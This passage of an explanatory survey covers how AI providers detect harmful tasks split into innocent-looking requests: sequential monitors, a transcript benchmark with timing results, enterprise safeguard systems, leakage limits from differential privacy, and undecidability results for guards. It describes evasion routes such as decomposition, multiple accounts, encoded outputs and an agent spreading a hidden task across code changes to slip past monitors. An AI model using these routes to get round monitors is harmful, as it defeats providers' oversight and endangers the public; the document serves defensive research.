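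Storing only 30 requests limits the resources the monitor needs. But the monitor selects them with a filter that scores each request alone, so it has the same weakness as a per-example filter. If the parts of a harmful project look no worse than the user's other requests, the stored 30 are in effect a random sample. For a user with 400 requests, of which five matter, the chance that all five are in the sample is less than one in 500,000. Audit Expert could use algebra to determine exactly what to keep in its log, but a monitor of ordinary language can only estimate which requests will matter.

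Giving a monitor more history may not be enough either. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the task, and only one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it.

In *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors* (2025), Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed inexpensive sequential monitors. After each new message, these reread everything the user has sent so far and estimate the probability that it serves a harmful goal. The researchers also built a human-checked set of harmful tasks split into innocent-looking steps, along with harmless counterparts.

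### When to raise the alarm

Pramod and colleagues turned those tasks into full transcripts in which an AI agent carries out the user's requests with tools such as email. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. In 1,164 of them, the user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests, and half of those also have harmless requests mixed in. Most of the others test a different threat, in which the harmful instruction is hidden in something the agent reads.

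Monitors differ in which part of the conversation they read, how often they give a score from 1 to 10, and how they arrive at that score. A monitor raises an alarm at the first message whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

A lower threshold brings earlier alarms but also more false ones. Suppose the scores in a harmful conversation run 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9. With a threshold of 8, the alarm comes at the fifth message. With a threshold of 5, it comes at the third, but a harmless conversation that scores 2, 3, 5, 4 also triggers an alarm.

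An alarm can come too early even in a conversation that turns out to be harmful. In one transcript, the agent commits at message 25 to sending an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it has done anything wrong, while one at message 71 would come after the damage. The benchmark therefore checks whether the first alarm falls inside a "harm window", which here runs from message 25 to message 68.

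All the monitors in the table run on Google's Gemma 4 26B model, with thresholds that wrongly flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. The researchers chose the best threshold for each column, so the two columns can use different ones.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First alarm inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
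| The whole conversation, judging the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that another model picks out of the conversation | 93% | 50% |
| User and tool messages, with Chen and colleagues' basic prompt | 94% | 14% |

Memory raised the detection rate from 78% to as much as 96%. But even the best monitor gave a well-timed alarm in only half of the harmful conversations, and nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early. The researchers read 21 of these early alarms. Most concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one came before anything harmful had appeared.

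This standard may be too strict, since a provider might welcome a slightly early warning. When the researchers also counted alarms up to four messages before the window, the well-timed share rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked. But they picked the best thresholds after seeing the results. When they fixed the thresholds in advance, as a real provider must, the share fell by about 12 points on average.

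Monitors also raised false alarms when the agent refused at the first harmful step and no harm followed. Even the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations on most of the models tested.

A false positive rate of 10% is far too high for a large service, where nearly all conversations are harmless. AI models also wrote nearly all the text in these transcripts, and Pramod and colleagues caution that good results do not show how well a monitor would catch someone deliberately evading it.

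In fine-tuning, timing matters mainly when a customer uploads a series of files, because the provider must decide after each one whether to continue.

### When the set is larger than one upload

A customer might train a model on one file in January and fine-tune the same model on another in March. If each file contains half of a password, an audit of either file alone finds nothing. But the March model has been trained on both files, so the provider can test that model. The provider can also audit the two files together if it has kept the first one and a record of which uploads went into which model.

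If the customer trains a separate model on each file, no training run combines the two, and harm arises only if someone combines the models' answers, as an inferential adversary would. The files may also come from different accounts, so the provider has no obvious reason to compare them. Checking every combination of uploads is as impractical as checking every combination of lines within one file.

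Brown and colleagues assume that a provider can link all of a user's requests across sessions. People who use several accounts break this assumption, much as colluding users defeat a database auditor. Pooling everyone's history, as a database owner can, is unlikely to work for an AI provider. Thousands of unrelated customers will together have asked for the parts of almost anything, so their pooled history would always look suspicious. The provider needs evidence that particular accounts belong together, such as a shared payment card.

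Sometimes no single company sees all the activity that adds up to harm. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, ICLR, 2026) reports that training an open-weight model on harmless answers from another company's well-protected model can make it more capable of harm. The company that supplied the answers saw only permitted requests and had no part in the training.

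### What OpenAI and Anthropic now do

Many business customers insist on zero data retention, which means the AI company does not keep prompts or replies after processing a request. The AI company then can't look back at these customers' earlier requests, so its safety systems have to judge each one separately.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided that this was no longer good enough. The company argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so a provider has to store data long enough to connect them. Starting with its Fable 5 model, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Many customers found this hard to accept, especially in regulated industries such as banking. Anthropic and OpenAI have since built systems that analyse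 a stored record of a customer's requests without letting their staff read it.

OpenAI announced its version, Private Safety Processing, on August 19, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, such as repeated probing of safeguards or coordination between accounts. The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's infrastructure under encryption keys the customer holds. If the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but does not see the prompts or replies. Customers can investigate using their own records and can share some of them with OpenAI to appeal.

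OpenAI's documentation describes two variants. The first keeps the zero-retention promise and requires the customer to provide the storage. In the second, called Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs that its staff can't review unless the law requires it.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026 and opened the public beta in late November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Customers can store their activity data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen login details. When the system detects a threat, it creates a "Safety Case" that the customer's security team can retrieve and investigate (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch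 rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

A system that reads one customer's records can connect an employee's requests on Monday with a colleague's on Friday. Connecting requests from two unrelated customers is harder, because their records may be in separate storage under separate keys. Both companies mention misuse spread across accounts, but neither says in its announcement whether its system compares the records of different customers. Anthropic's coverage is also divided between platforms, because on Amazon's Bedrock service and on Google's own deployment of Claude, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment.

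### What it costs in privacy, and who can check an alert

Under the older form of zero retention, the AI company did not keep a hospital's prompts after replying to them. A monitor that checks requests against earlier ones needs someone to store them. Giving the customer control of the storage and the keys reduces the risk that the AI company's staff will read the prompts, but the customer has to pay for the storage, and a thief who breaks into it now has more to steal. Anthropic's *API and data retention* also allows the company to keep flagged prompts and replies for up to two years, even under a zero-retention arrangement. It does not cover how this applies when the content is in the customer's own storage.

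The same secrecy makes alerts hard to check. OpenAI can't read the requests behind an alert, so it needs the customer's help to tell a real threat from a false alarm. If the culprit is a rogue employee or someone using a stolen password, the customer has good reason to investigate honestly. But if the organisation itself is misusing the model, the alert goes to the culprit and may reveal what the monitor noticed, just as refusing a fine-tuning file can.

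Even an honest customer may struggle to investigate an alert about harm spread across requests, because the reviewer has to work out what a few dozen innocent requests have in common when none is obviously harmful. An Anthropic Safety Case contains neither prompts nor replies, so the reviewer must look them up in the customer's own storage. OpenAI promises customers full alerts in its announcement, but its developer reference describes a safety alert that omits the stated reason when the customer has zero retention. That reference does not mention Private Safety Processing and may concern a separate system.

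Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, acknowledges some of these difficulties in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, listing appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Remote attestation is a promising tool that lets a customer verify that the program processing its data is the one it agreed to, but it can't show that the program's alerts are correct. Showing that would require a detection rate and a false positive rate, which neither company included in its announcement.

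### Neither system covers fine-tuning files

OpenAI's documentation lists fine-tuning jobs and uploaded files as ineligible for zero retention and Private Retention, and the same limits apply to zero retention with Private Safety Processing. Requests to a tuned model may be eligible because they can go through the ordinary chat service, which both variants cover. Anthropic's list of features for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards does not include fine-tuning, and it marks uploaded files as ineligible.

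For fine-tuning, though, OpenAI has less need of a system that hides content from its own staff. It keeps uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them, so it could compare a customer's new file with earlier ones it still holds. OpenAI has not said whether it does this. If the customer deleted an earlier file before uploading the next, OpenAI would have only the tuned model and any remaining abuse-monitoring logs, which it keeps for up to 30 days unless it has a legal or safety reason to keep them longer.

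## How much usefulness must be given up to limit leakage?

A service can add random errors to its answers or withhold some of them, so that even a large collection reveals little. This is an alternative to monitoring for suspicious patterns. Researchers have worked out how much usefulness honest users lose as a result, first for databases and more recently for AI models.

### Small errors don't protect a large database

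Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, proved that a little noise is not enough to protect a statistical database if users can ask many questions about any groups they like. Denning and Schlörer had thought in 1983 that a little noise, combined with simple restrictions, could protect one.

The database has *n* records, each a 1 or 0 indicating, for example, whether a patient has a certain disease. A user names a group and asks how many of its members have the disease, and the system gives an answer that is wrong by at most *E*. The theorem shows that if *E* is well below the square root of *n*, a user who asks roughly *n*(log *n*)² questions can almost certainly reconstruct nearly the whole database. The share of records the user gets wrong shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

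The proof is easiest to follow if the user asks about every possible group, then looks for any list of diagnoses that fits all the answers to within *E*. Such a list exists because the true one fits. Suppose *w* healthy patients are wrongly marked ill in the list the user finds. For the group of just those patients, the list's total is *w* and the true total is 0. The system's answer is within *E* of both, so *w* is at most 2*E*. By the same argument, at most 2*E* ill patients are wrongly marked healthy. With 1,000 patients and errors of up to 10, the user gets at least 960 diagnoses right.

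Nobody could ask about all 2^1,000 groups, but random groups work nearly as well. Suppose there are a million patients, each answer is off by up to 10, and a list has the wrong value for 100,000 of the patients. The user tosses a coin for each patient to decide who is in the group. Some of the list's mistakes raise its total and others lower it, but they rarely cancel exactly, and the total is typically off by about 150. The list can fit the answer only if its total is within 20 of the true one, which happens at most about 10% of the time. After 310,000 random questions, fewer than one for every three patients, almost certainly no list with that many mistakes still fits all the answers. Testing the lists one by one would take far too long, so Dinur and Nissim ask somewhat more questions and use a standard optimisation method to find a good list quickly.

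The square root appears because random mistakes partly cancel. If a list is wrong about a fixed share of *n* patients, its total for a random group is off by an amount proportional to √*n*, so much smaller errors in the reported totals can't hide the list's mistakes.

Dwork and Nissim write in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that the noise needed to prevent this makes the database almost useless, unless the number of questions is small compared with the number of records. How much the noise matters depends on the question. With a million patients, an error of √*n* is 1,000, which hardly matters in a count of half a million women but can make a count of people with a rare disease useless.

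Real databases don't usually let users choose groups at random. In *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, Asghar and Kaafar (2019) studied the program behind an online tool for Australian census tables. They could not see how to apply this kind of reconstruction to it because it restricts queries tightly. But they found that a user with enough queries could still remove the noise it adds, which stays within a small, fixed range. They recommended adding more noise as the number of queries grows. The US Census Bureau has also run a reconstruction attack to test the risk from published statistics, according to the privacy blog *Ted is writing things*.

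### Differential privacy

Differential privacy grew out of Dinur and Nissim's result. It limits how much any one record can affect what the system releases, instead of screening for dangerous questions.

Let *M* be a procedure that takes a database and produces a partly random output, and let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that differ in one record. *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

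Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

Pr means probability, *e* is about 2.718, and *ε* is a number the owner chooses. With *ε* = 0.1, changing one patient's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.105. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether that patient is ill. The owner can achieve this for a count by adding random noise with an average size of 1/*ε*, which here is 10 people.

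The guarantee weakens predictably as the number of questions or records grows. In *Differential Privacy*, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) call these effects composition and group privacy, and treat both as inherent properties of the definition.

Composition describes how leakage accumulates over several questions about the same database. If each answer can change a probability by a factor of *e*^*ε*, two answers together can change it by *e*^*ε* × *e*^*ε* = *e*^(2*ε*), so the *ε* values add. Suppose a hospital with a million patients allows a total *ε* of 1. Splitting this equally among 100 questions gives each an *ε* of 0.01 and an average error of 100 people. With a million questions, each gets an *ε* of one millionth, and the average error is a million people, which is the size of the database.

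With more careful accounting and a slightly looser guarantee, the noise only has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of questions. For a million questions and a million patients, the error is again on the scale of √*n*, where Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction stops working. The owner only has to keep a running total of *ε*, whereas older rules required checking which groups overlap.

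Group privacy concerns databases that differ in several records. One database can be turned into another that differs in *k* records by changing one record at a time. Each change multiplies a probability by at most *e*^*ε*, so *k* changes multiply it by at most *e*^(*kε*). Microsoft's *Database Privacy* therefore describes protection for any individual or "small" group. The hospital can still publish useful figures because they are useful for showing a pattern across thousands of patients, while the secret to protect belongs to a single patient.

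### What the bound means for a training file

A provider could apply the same definition to fine-tuning. *M* would be the training procedure, which takes the customer's file and outputs the tuned model. *S* could be the set of models that answer harmful requests. Differentially private training would then guarantee that no single example makes such a model much more likely.

Assembled harm needs many examples, though. Suppose training on a harmless file has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful model, and *ε* = 0.1. The guarantee then allows the following:

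| Examples replaced with harmful ones | Largest increase in a probability | Highest possible chance of a harmful model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 0.27% |
| 50 | 148 times | 15% |
| 100 | about 22,000 times | over 99.99% |

At 100 examples, the guarantee is practically worthless because it can't rule out that the examples will corrupt the model, though this doesn't mean they will.

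If the provider chose a much smaller *ε*, such as 0.001, even 1,000 examples could multiply the chance of a harmful model by at most 2.7. But the same limit applies whatever the examples teach, including when a law firm uploads 1,000 letters to teach the model its house style. If training on an unrelated file had a 1% chance of producing a model that writes in that style, training on the firm's own letters would have at most a 2.7% chance, so the firm would almost never get the model it paid for.

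A hospital can protect one patient's record and still publish patterns across many patients. But in fine-tuning, both the useful behaviour and the assembled harm are patterns across many examples, so a leakage limit that ignores content and is tight enough to prevent the harm also prevents the useful behaviour.

The bound is more useful against a few bad examples in an otherwise good file. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) applies it to an attacker who can change at most *k* items in somebody else's training data. The paper gives each possible model a score, which is lower the closer the model comes to what the attacker wants. If scores are never negative and *J* is the average score after training on clean data, changing *k* items can't reduce the average below *e*^(−*kε*) × *J*. To reduce it by a factor of *τ*, the attacker must change at least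 (1/*ε*) × ln *τ* items, where ln is the natural logarithm. With *ε* = 0.1, halving the average score takes at least seven changes, and cutting it to a hundredth takes at least 47.

This formula does not include the size of the file, which is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the effect of poisoned samples depends largely on their number. In Ma and colleagues' experiments with simple statistical models, changing ten items achieved little, and attacks became more effective as the number rose from 20 to 100. Even the best attacks fell short of the theoretical limit. Ma and colleagues suggest that the limit may be too pessimistic for particular training methods, or that stronger attacks may exist. Either way, the result would help a law firm whose file someone had tampered with more than it would help a provider whose customer wrote the whole file.

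Practical methods for training neural networks usually offer only a weaker guarantee. Gaboardi's lecture slides, *Differential Privacy*, define a version that adds a small number *δ* to the right-hand side of the inequality. This added term also grows as more examples change. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* at one in a million, it reaches about 0.21 for 100 examples, so the guarantee would allow a 21% chance of a harmful model even if the harmless file could never have produced one.

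### A limit on forbidden knowledge

Differential privacy limits the influence of each record or example, whatever it contains. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* proposes a limit that applies only to forbidden knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues designed it for requests to an already trained model, where an "inferential adversary" combines permitted answers to infer forbidden knowledge.

Their leakage score, *p*′ × log(*p*′/*p*), applies to questions with one correct answer. The general definition also covers requests with many forbidden answers, such as a request for malware, which countless different programs would satisfy. Let *A* be the set of forbidden answers to such a request. For each answer *a* in *A*, let *p*(*a*) be the adversary's initial confidence in it and *p*(*a*|*h*) the confidence after reading a collection of replies *h*. Impermissible information leakage is the sum, over every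 *a* in *A*, of

*p*(*a*|*h*) × log(*p*(*a*|*h*)/*p*(*a*)).

The sum includes only forbidden answers. The provider has no reason to object, for example, if a would-be bomb-maker becomes convinced of a method that doesn't work.

A service meets the information-censorship condition for *m* requests if the average leakage never exceeds a chosen limit, even for the most revealing *m* requests and the adversary who would gain most from them. The average is over all the replies the model might give, since it may reply differently to the same request. The provider has to specify which adversaries to consider.

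Checking every possible set of *m* requests is infeasible, so Glukhov and colleagues start with a limit *λ* on what one reply can leak. They prove that *m* replies leak at most *mλ* plus a term for how the replies depend on one another. That term is zero if the replies are independent given the forbidden answer, and the limits then add up much as *ε* does in differential privacy.

The extra term can account for all of the assembled harm. When a secret is split into two shares, *λ* is zero, but the extra term is positive because anyone who knows the secret can predict the second share from the first. A limit on each reply therefore controls the total only if the provider also knows how the replies combine.

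### Blank replies as a defence

The proposed mechanism adapts randomised response, a survey technique that protects people who answer sensitive questions. The service sends the model's real reply with probability *t* and otherwise sends a blank. Let *L* be the average leakage from the most revealing request without this protection. A blank leaks nothing, so the average falls to *t* × *L*, and the provider meets the limit by setting

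*t* = *λ*/*L*,

or *t* = 1 if *L* is already below *λ*. Chance alone determines which replies are blank, so a blank reveals nothing about the reply it replaced. In this respect the mechanism resembles a simulatable auditor, whose refusals are also uninformative.

For example, suppose a forbidden question has four possible answers, one of them correct. The adversary starts with 25% confidence in the correct answer, and the most revealing reply raises that to 90%. With natural logarithms, *L* = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.15. The provider wants ten requests to leak no more than 0.5 in total, equivalent to confidence rising from 25% to about 59%. If dependence between the replies adds no leakage, each request may leak 0.05, so *t* = 0.05/1.15, or about 4.3%. The service would answer one request in 23 and send a blank for the rest.

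Even this severe restriction leaves a considerable risk, because it limits only the average leakage. If the adversary sends the most revealing request ten times, there is about a 36% chance that the service answers at least once and the adversary becomes 90% confident. The average leakage is 0.36 × 1.15, or about 0.41, which is within the limit of 0.5. A provider might accept a 36% risk for a minor harm, but not for instructions for making a biological weapon. After 100 attempts the chance would be almost 99%, so the provider would also have to stop people from using extra accounts to get more attempts.

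### What harmless users lose

If a blank is useless to a harmless user, randomised response multiplies the expected usefulness of a reply by *t*. In the example, harmless users would lose about 96% of that usefulness.

A better mechanism might do less damage, so Glukhov and colleagues also derive a limit that applies to every mechanism that meets the condition. Let *U* be how much a harmless user learns from one reply about a question of their own. Then

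*U* ≤ *λ* + *H* + *R*.

*H* is how uncertain someone would still be about the harmless question if they knew the answer to the forbidden one. *R* is how much the reply raises the adversary's confidence in answers that are not forbidden. The inequality must hold for every forbidden question and every adversary on the provider's list, so the combination with the smallest *H* + *R* sets the limit.

Suppose the harmless question also has four equally likely answers, so a complete reply would be worth ln 4, or about 1.39. Keep *λ* at 0.05 and let *R* be zero:

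| How the harmless question relates to the forbidden one | *H* | Most the user can learn | Share of a complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two are the same | 0 | 0.05 | 4% |
| The forbidden answer narrows the harmless one from four options to two | 0.69 | 0.74 | 54% |
| The two are unrelated | 1.39 | 1.39 | 100% |

A provider that tells a poisoner almost nothing must also tell almost nothing to a toxicologist who asks the same question, whatever mechanism it uses. Someone who asks about an unrelated subject need not lose anything. The loss of usefulness therefore depends on how much useful and dangerous knowledge overlap, and they overlap a good deal in subjects such as biology and computer security.

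Randomised response sacrifices much more usefulness than the bound requires if the provider applies it to every request, because even harmless questions, such as those about gardening, would usually get blanks. The provider could apply it only to requests that might leak something forbidden, but would then need to recognise them, and the parts of a decomposed request can each look harmless.

### What the provider has to know first

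Glukhov and colleagues' guarantee covers only questions the provider has listed as forbidden. The published version of their paper used 744 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Safety filters had flagged these questions, but subject experts had not considered them explicitly dangerous, so the list depended partly on the filters.

Some harms from fine-tuning, such as a weaker tendency to challenge delusions, don't take the form of an answer, so no list of forbidden facts would cover them.

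The provider also has to guess what adversaries already know. In the numerical example, if the provider considers only experts who start with 80% confidence, the revealing reply leaks about 0.11, and the service can answer 47% of requests. If it also considers beginners who start with 1% confidence, the same reply leaks about 4.05, and the service can answer only one request in 81.

The guarantee can also fail if the list leaves someone out. For example, if a provider overlooks someone who already holds one share of a secret, it will judge that a reply containing the other share is harmless.

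*The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017) describes differential privacy's protection as meaningful whatever outside information an adversary has, so a provider doesn't need a model of the adversary. This is possible because the guarantee is narrower, limiting only what can be learned from the inclusion of any one person's record. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, people will raise their estimate of a smoker's risk, but they would have done so without that smoker's record, so this doesn't count as a breach. That rule is sensible for medical research, but it doesn't help a provider worried that someone will learn a dangerous general fact.

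A stricter standard, inferential privacy, limits what an adversary can infer about a secret from information correlated with it. *Inferentially-Private Private Information* (2025) uses such a standard to measure leakage to an adversary who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. Inferential privacy is closer to what a provider needs, but how much a correlation reveals depends on what the adversary already believes, so applying the standard still requires a model of those beliefs.

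Finally, the provider has to know *L*, which depends on the most revealing request anyone could send. Testing can find revealing requests, but it can't show that no more revealing one exists. If the provider underestimates *L*, it sets *t* too high and breaks the limit without noticing.

Fine-tuning makes this harder because each upload changes the model. The 100 everyday instructions that weakened Llama 3.1's refusals would also have changed how much it leaked, so a provider would have to estimate *L* again for every tuned model. If the customer's file contains new knowledge, the provider may also need to update the list of forbidden questions.

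### From proof to practice

Nobody appears to have built an information-censorship mechanism for a fine-tuning service. Glukhov and colleagues analysed randomised response mathematically, but their experiments tested other defences. Developers train models with differential privacy, but they use it to protect the people whose data is in the training set, not to limit what a customer can teach a model.

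Glukhov and colleagues suggest that unlearning, which tries to remove selected knowledge from a model, might eventually offer a way to build such a mechanism. It would need a guarantee, which current methods lack. In their experiments, decomposition was about as effective after a model had undergone one kind of unlearning as before. A customer could also put the removed knowledge back through fine-tuning.

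The closest working system, described in *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025), screens documents before release. It divides information into a large body that is already widely known and a smaller set being considered for release, then tries to identify items in the smaller set that would make a protected fact easier to infer. A provider faces much the same task when it decides whether a new file is safe to combine with what the base model already knows. Rollings and Oard report that existing techniques gave some protection, but that a system's skill at inferring facts may be a poor guide to its skill at preventing others from inferring them. A provider therefore couldn't assume that a more capable model would be better at deciding what to withhold.

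## What do the undecidability results rule out?

Testing can't prove that a provider has found the most revealing request anyone could send. For some related questions, researchers have proved that no method always gives the right answer.

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs. Undecidability is a stronger obstacle than the coNP-completeness of auditing yes-or-no data, because an auditor with enough time can still solve a coNP-complete problem correctly in every case. Several papers use undecidability to argue that no filter for language models can be perfect. How much this matters for a fine-tuning upload depends on what their theorems assume.

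### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The best-known undecidable question is whether a given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer it for all programs.

No checker can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program called Contrary that takes the text of a program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the checker predicts that it would stop, Contrary runs forever. Otherwise, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker's prediction is wrong.

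*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety. An AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper must decide whether each one could ever "open the safe", which stands for any forbidden action. One program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The conjecture has no exceptions below 4 × 10^18, so the program would look harmless in every practical test run. A test run can prove that a program is unsafe, but never that it is safe.

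In 1951 Henry Rice extended Turing's result to every question about what programs do, except trivial ones that have the same answer for all programs. An algorithm can check whether a program's text contains the word "delete", but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever delete a file.

The proof reduces the halting problem to any such question. Suppose a rule permits a program that does nothing and forbids a program *q*. For any program *e*, we can build a program that runs *e* with no visible effect and then, if *e* stops, behaves like *q*. This program breaks the rule exactly when *e* stops, so a perfect checker for the rule would solve the halting problem. If the rule forbids doing nothing, the same argument works with a permitted program as *q*.

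A gatekeeper might admit only programs that it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle shows how to write a safe program that such a gatekeeper will never admit. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that meets the gatekeeper's standards, and does harm only if it finds one. If the gatekeeper's proofs are reliable, no such proof exists, so the program searches forever and does no harm. It only needs to be slightly longer than the gatekeeper's proof-checker.

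The undecidability results describe worst cases. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that a short test run usually gave the right answer. The hard cases were programs designed to defeat the checker.

### Can a right ever leak?

Computer security had its own undecidability result long before language models. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied systems that control who may use which files. The system keeps a table of rights, such as this one for two users and two files:

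| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Users change the table with commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then makes a fixed list of changes, such as adding a right or creating a file. Before giving Joe the right to read Data, Sam wants to know whether any series of permitted commands could pass that right to a stranger. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

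Their proof makes an access-control system imitate a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless row of cells. Each user represents a cell, and a chain of ownership rights puts the users in order. A right that a user holds over itself records the symbol in that cell. Another right marks the cell being read and the machine's current state. Each command carries out one step, creating a new user whenever the machine reaches a new cell. When the machine finishes, the command enters a special right that was not in the table before. That right leaks if and only if the machine finishes, so an algorithm that predicted every leak would solve the halting problem.

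The commands are very simple and have no loops, but users can create new users and files without limit. If nobody can create anything, the question becomes decidable, although no fast method is known. Forbidding only deletion leaves it undecidable, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, one of which several textbooks had copied. The main result stands, and they extended it to a more natural definition of a leak, in which a right must appear in a cell that didn't contain it at the start. The original definition also counts a right that disappears from a cell and later returns to it.

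Harrison and colleagues did not think their result should discourage people who verify operating systems. It meant they had to work on restricted classes of systems or on one system at a time. In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a particular system for which an algorithm can settle the question in time proportional to the system's size, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a security textbook chapter.

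### Judging programs by what they do

In their 2023 paper on censorship, Glukhov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to language models. They assume that the model's inputs or outputs include programs, and that the provider permits some programs and forbids others based on their behaviour. It follows directly from Rice's theorem that no filter can be right about every program.

Rice's theorem concerns programs of any length on computers with unlimited memory. Models do write programs, but their replies and the computers that run them are finite, so Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem "does not technically apply". They add that judging what a program will do is still difficult in practice, as the long struggle to detect malware shows.

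A provider can also limit the number of steps over which it judges a program's behaviour. Whether a program deletes a file in its first million steps is decidable, because the provider can run it for that long and check. A useful filter also does not have to be right about every program. A filter that is wrong about one program in a billion fails the theorem's standard but might serve a provider very well, unless an attacker can find that program.

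Rice's theorem is about programs, and many fine-tuning files contain none. The theorem does not bear directly on whether training on 200 opinions about economics will make a model more extreme.

### When the reader may know a code

Glukhov and colleagues' other theorem concerns a filter that has access only to the model's output and must decide whether the output's meaning is permitted. The theorem covers outputs of limited length, so it applies even though real systems are finite.

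Suppose a model is allowed to output a cake recipe but not a bomb recipe. Some reversible code turns the bomb recipe into the cake recipe, and a filter can't distinguish an ordinary cake recipe from an encoded bomb recipe when the text is the same. If the reader may know the code, the filter has to treat the cake recipe as forbidden. The same argument applies to every other permitted output, so a provider that forbids any output must forbid them all.

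The conclusion is so extreme that at least one of the premises must be doubtful:

| Premise | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| The model can apply any reversible code that a user describes | Models made mistakes in 2023, but a model that can run programs makes fewer |
| A coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the reader can decode it | Reasonable, since the reader ends up with the same content |
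| The reader may know any code at all, and the provider doesn't know which | Much too strong for most readers |

A user can write a code that turns one particular bomb recipe into one particular cake recipe only if they already have the bomb recipe. A user who wants to learn something new needs a general-purpose code, and simple ones usually produce text that looks nothing like a recipe. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers often won't know which outputs the filter permits. They also argue that if a provider allowed only a short list of approved replies, a coded text would be very unlikely to match one by chance, because the list would contain only a tiny fraction of all possible strings. But such a list would make the model far less useful.

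The theorem also does not cover filters that read the user's request along with the reply. A request that describes a code gives the filter more information, but Glukhov and colleagues argue that judging program-like instructions raises the problem of undecidability again.

A fine-tuning provider knows more about the reader of an uploaded file, because during training that reader is the base model, and the provider can test it. The provider still does not know what the customer can decode, which matters once the tuned model starts replying.

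### When an exact guard exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, model a policy as a fixed set of forbidden strings and a guard as a program that reads a prompt and an output and always reaches a verdict. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if every finite string is a possible output of the language model, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

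One direction is easy. If an algorithm decides the policy, the guard can run it on each output.

For the other direction, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a string *w* is forbidden. They try all combinations of prompts and random choices in a fixed order until the language model produces *w*. The search must end, because the model can produce every string. They then give the guard *w* and the prompt that produced it, and because the guard is exact, it classifies *w* correctly. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy, so an exact guard cannot exist if the policy is undecidable.

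A guard for an undecidable policy must also make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a list of corrections would turn it into an exact guard. So a guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, and a guard that passes every permitted output also passes infinitely many forbidden ones. Randomising the guard doesn't help, because for every randomised guard there is at least one output that it gets wrong at least half the time.

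What the policy forbids determines whether exactness is possible:

| The policy forbids | Exact guard for a model that can output any string? |
|---|---|
| Texts that contain a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic, but no true ones | No |
| Programs that ever perform a harmful action | No |
| Programs that perform a harmful action within a fixed number of steps | Yes |
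| Messages that would lead a perfectly obedient reader, with unlimited time and memory, to do harm | No |

The result in the last row concerns a reader who carries out any program exactly. Amer and colleagues stress that it is not a theorem about persuading people.

### What the guard theorem leaves open

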